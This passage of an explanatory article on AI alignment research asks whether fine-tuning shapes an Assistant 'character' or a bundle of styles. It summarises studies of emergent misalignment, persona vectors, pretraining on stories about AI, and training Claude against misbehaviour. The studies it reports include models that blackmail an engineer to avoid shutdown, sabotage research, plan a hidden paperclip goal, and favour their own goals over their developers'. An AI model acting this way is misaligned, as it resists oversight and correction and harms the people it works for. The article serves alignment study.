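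Suppose the Assistant is careful with probability 0.9 and malicious with probability 0.1. A careful programmer writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 20% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for careful and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for malicious, so the probability of malice rises to 0.69. If the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would have supplied it, the probability would stay at 0.1. Marks and colleagues expect training to have a similar effect, although it does not carry out this calculation.

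A rival reading is that a character is a bundle of styles and phrases that tend to occur together. Insults, conspiracy theories and bad advice may share many texts, so a model could learn them as a class, much as it learns months or animals. Training that makes one more likely would then make the others more likely too, without any representation of a person who has reasons for them. The two readings lead to different expectations:

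| Test | Character | Bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Same bad responses, but with an innocent reason | Little spread to other topics | Similar spread |
| Same content in a different format or length | Similar effect | Different effect |
| Stories with several kinds of character | The Assistant acquires the traits of those it resembles | It acquires the most common traits |
| Situations unlike the training text | Changes carry over | Changes fade |

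Some evidence that seems to favour the character reading also fits word co-occurrence. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The model may have produced a goal to suit a fictional AI. But it may also have mentioned paperclips because they often appear in text near "AI" and "secret goal", as eucalyptus does near "koala".

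### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that after 6,000 such examples, a model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

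When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code's effect therefore depended on why the model was writing it, which is strong evidence against an account based only on the words of the responses. Developers now apply this idea in inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts.

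Inoculation prompting may protect less than it appears to. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that after inoculation prompting, general tests missed misalignment that still appeared on prompts resembling the training prompts. The innocent explanation apparently tied the misbehaviour to certain cues instead of preventing it. The bundle reading can explain this if the bundle includes the words of the prompt.

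*Knowingly Wrong* also cites a finding that fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more "evil". Faulty algebra and cruelty share little vocabulary, so a direct link between words is an unlikely explanation. Marks and colleagues summarize another experiment, in which training a model on archaic bird names led it to write that the United States has 38 states. They infer that the Assistant had become a speaker from the nineteenth century. However, old names and old facts occur in the same books, so the period of a text could be a hidden variable, like the time of year in the research on months, and could explain the result without a person.

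Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models towards and away from misalignment. They reproduced the original effect, but found both changes were highly sensitive to features such as the length of the responses. Misaligned models had seemed to recover quickly with a little good training, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. The character reading does not obviously explain this.

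The misbehaviour also varies more than we would expect if the models were all playing the same villain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared fine-tuned models on eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with the same overall rate could show different mixes of them. The results also depended on which model judged the answers and where the researchers set the threshold. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that some questions drew more misaligned answers than others, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

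In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to show traits in one subject area and tested for those traits in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over strongly, but evil carried over much less. Earlier safety training may explain the difference by suppressing evil.

How far a trait spreads may still be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a trait's rate in the training area often predicts its rate elsewhere through a straight line on the probit scale:

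Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a × Φ⁻¹(rate in training area) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a were 1 and b were −1, a trait in 84% of answers in the training area would appear in 50% of answers elsewhere. A formula like this could help developers anticipate side effects, but does not explain what is spreading.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises a third possibility, that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct as well as making the Assistant darker. A model damaged in this way would behave badly without having become any particular character.

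### Directions for character traits

Researchers can find directions in activation space for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, using the same methods they use to find other steering vectors. Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work on these "persona vectors" showing that both prompts and fine-tuning move a model's activations along them. The distance fine-tuning moved a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much the model showed the trait. Developers could therefore compare training data with the vectors and flag suspicious datasets before using them.

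*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether such directions cause the misbehaviour. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the researchers found a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning and were shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the parameter updates left it at 26.6%. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Coincidence is unlikely because removing the directions prevented misalignment and adding them produced it, but the experiment covers only one model.

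These results show that pretraining helps make emergent misalignment possible, but not that the directions represent a person. Word classes also correspond to directions, and the vector for "evil" can be split into parts for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so it looks rather like a bundle of associations. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This feature is closer to representing a character, though such quotations presumably have a recognizable style that it could be responding to instead.

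*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models, for sarcasm, deception and the personas people use to get around safety training. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written documents with relevant content did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. Either the format or the model's phrasing must matter. The bundle reading predicts this, and the character reading might too, because an answer to a user is better evidence of what the Assistant is like than somebody else's essay is.

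The Assistant has its own direction, which Anthropic calls the Assistant Axis. It lies close to the directions for helpful, professional people. The same axis exists in base models, so chat training did not create it. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's end of the axis, making it behave less like an assistant. Anthropic limits this drift by keeping activations along the axis within a set range. This prevented some harmful replies and, unlike prompting, does not depend on finding the right words.

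### Stories about AI in the training data

Novels and news articles contain many badly behaved AIs, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If a model learns from them how an AI assistant behaves, such stories could help cause the behavior they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The documents included news reports, research papers and science fiction.

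The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, it could make its successor loyal either to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

| Training text | Covered by the documents | Not covered |
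|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked just as well on questions that the documents did not cover. Adding bad examples had only a small effect, limited to questions that the documents covered. After identical chat training and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on added good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on added bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

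These are multiple-choice questions, so a model could do well by learning what kind of answer usually follows a mention of AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents with a different model and more realistic tests. The misaligned documents made the model worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chats and tasks, good and bad documents led to similar scores. OpenAI calls these early results and remains hopeful about other kinds of document. For now, the results are a good reason to doubt that a low score on two-choice questions means a model has acquired a better character.

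### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. They think it occurred because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so when the model had to act on its own, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving like the AIs in such stories. In a scenario about sabotaging research, the model behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. This could be because the name calls up a character, or because "Claude" is simply a word that accompanied good behaviour in training.

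Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They compared several training sets for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more reasoning about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
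| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect until the responses also gave reasons. Examples of the assistant giving advice were even more efficient, although in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to discuss it. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval.

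The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. This suggests the content of the reasoning matters more than the subject of the conversation, though the rewriting presumably also changed the style.

The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it corrected the tested behaviour but not the broader problem, which is dangerous because the tests can then no longer detect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than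 Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways.

A lack of reasons cannot fully explain the poor audit results, because the larger set of test-like cases included reasons. Those cases also closely resembled one another. In each, the assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, so the model could learn to behave well whenever it recognized that pattern. Advice about many different problems has no single pattern that the model could rely on in this way.

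In other experiments, the researchers used documents instead of conversations. They trained base models on articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, then on a generic set of chats. Training on more than 300 million tokens of such text, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well, reduced it from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from experiments with a different starting model, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

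The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They included the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, to show why it acted as it did. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Shared vocabulary between the stories and the tests does not easily explain this reduction. However, the researchers do not know which feature of the stories was responsible, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

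The improvement from the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. But the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully connected the character in the documents with the one in the conversation.

One more result fits the bundle reading better. Behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to the training prompts and made the developer's instructions more varied. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use. Unused tools should make no difference to how a person learns to be honest, but a model's behaviour may depend on how closely a new prompt resembles its training prompts.

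### Which character the Assistant takes after

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the two readings most directly. The researchers trained models on stories about people in which certain types of character had distinctive traits, then looked for those traits in the Assistant. The Assistant acquired them even when they appeared in only 2% of the stories and conflicted with its usual helpful persona. It still identified itself as an AI. When the stories contained two conflicting traits, the Assistant more often showed the trait of the character type it more closely resembled.

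The researchers also used prompts to give a base model different personas. A helpful persona acquired traits from the helpful characters in the stories, and an unhelpful persona from the unhelpful ones. Merely repeating common word patterns would not explain this difference, so the result is strong evidence against a word-by-word account of how models learn from stories.

It does not rule out the bundle reading. A model could learn that a trait goes with helpful-sounding speech in general, and then show the trait whenever it produces such speech. It would need to recognize a broad class of speakers, but not to represent what any of them believed or wanted. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) argues for a link between style and measured personality. Its models learned from text on different subjects, and the one whose training text had the least varied vocabulary scored high on agreeableness.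 Because subject and style both varied, the comparison cannot show which was responsible. A better test would use stories in which two characters speak alike but act from different motives.

The persona selection model is also difficult to refute. When a Claude model first denied and then confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8, Marks and colleagues attributed this to an author who was trying to portray the Assistant and failing. They give the same explanation for why meaningless strings of characters make a model comply with harmful requests. Both explanations are possible, but if humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and all other behaviour is explained as failed portrayal, the theory needs to predict in advance which will occur. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers.

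The character reading has the most trouble explaining how often training fails to carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also co-wrote the persona selection model. The two positions are compatible if some training teaches a model about a type of situation rather than about the Assistant, as training on cases resembling the blackmail test seems to have done. Developers then need to know beforehand which of these a set of examples will teach, but at present they mostly find out by testing the model in situations unlike its training.
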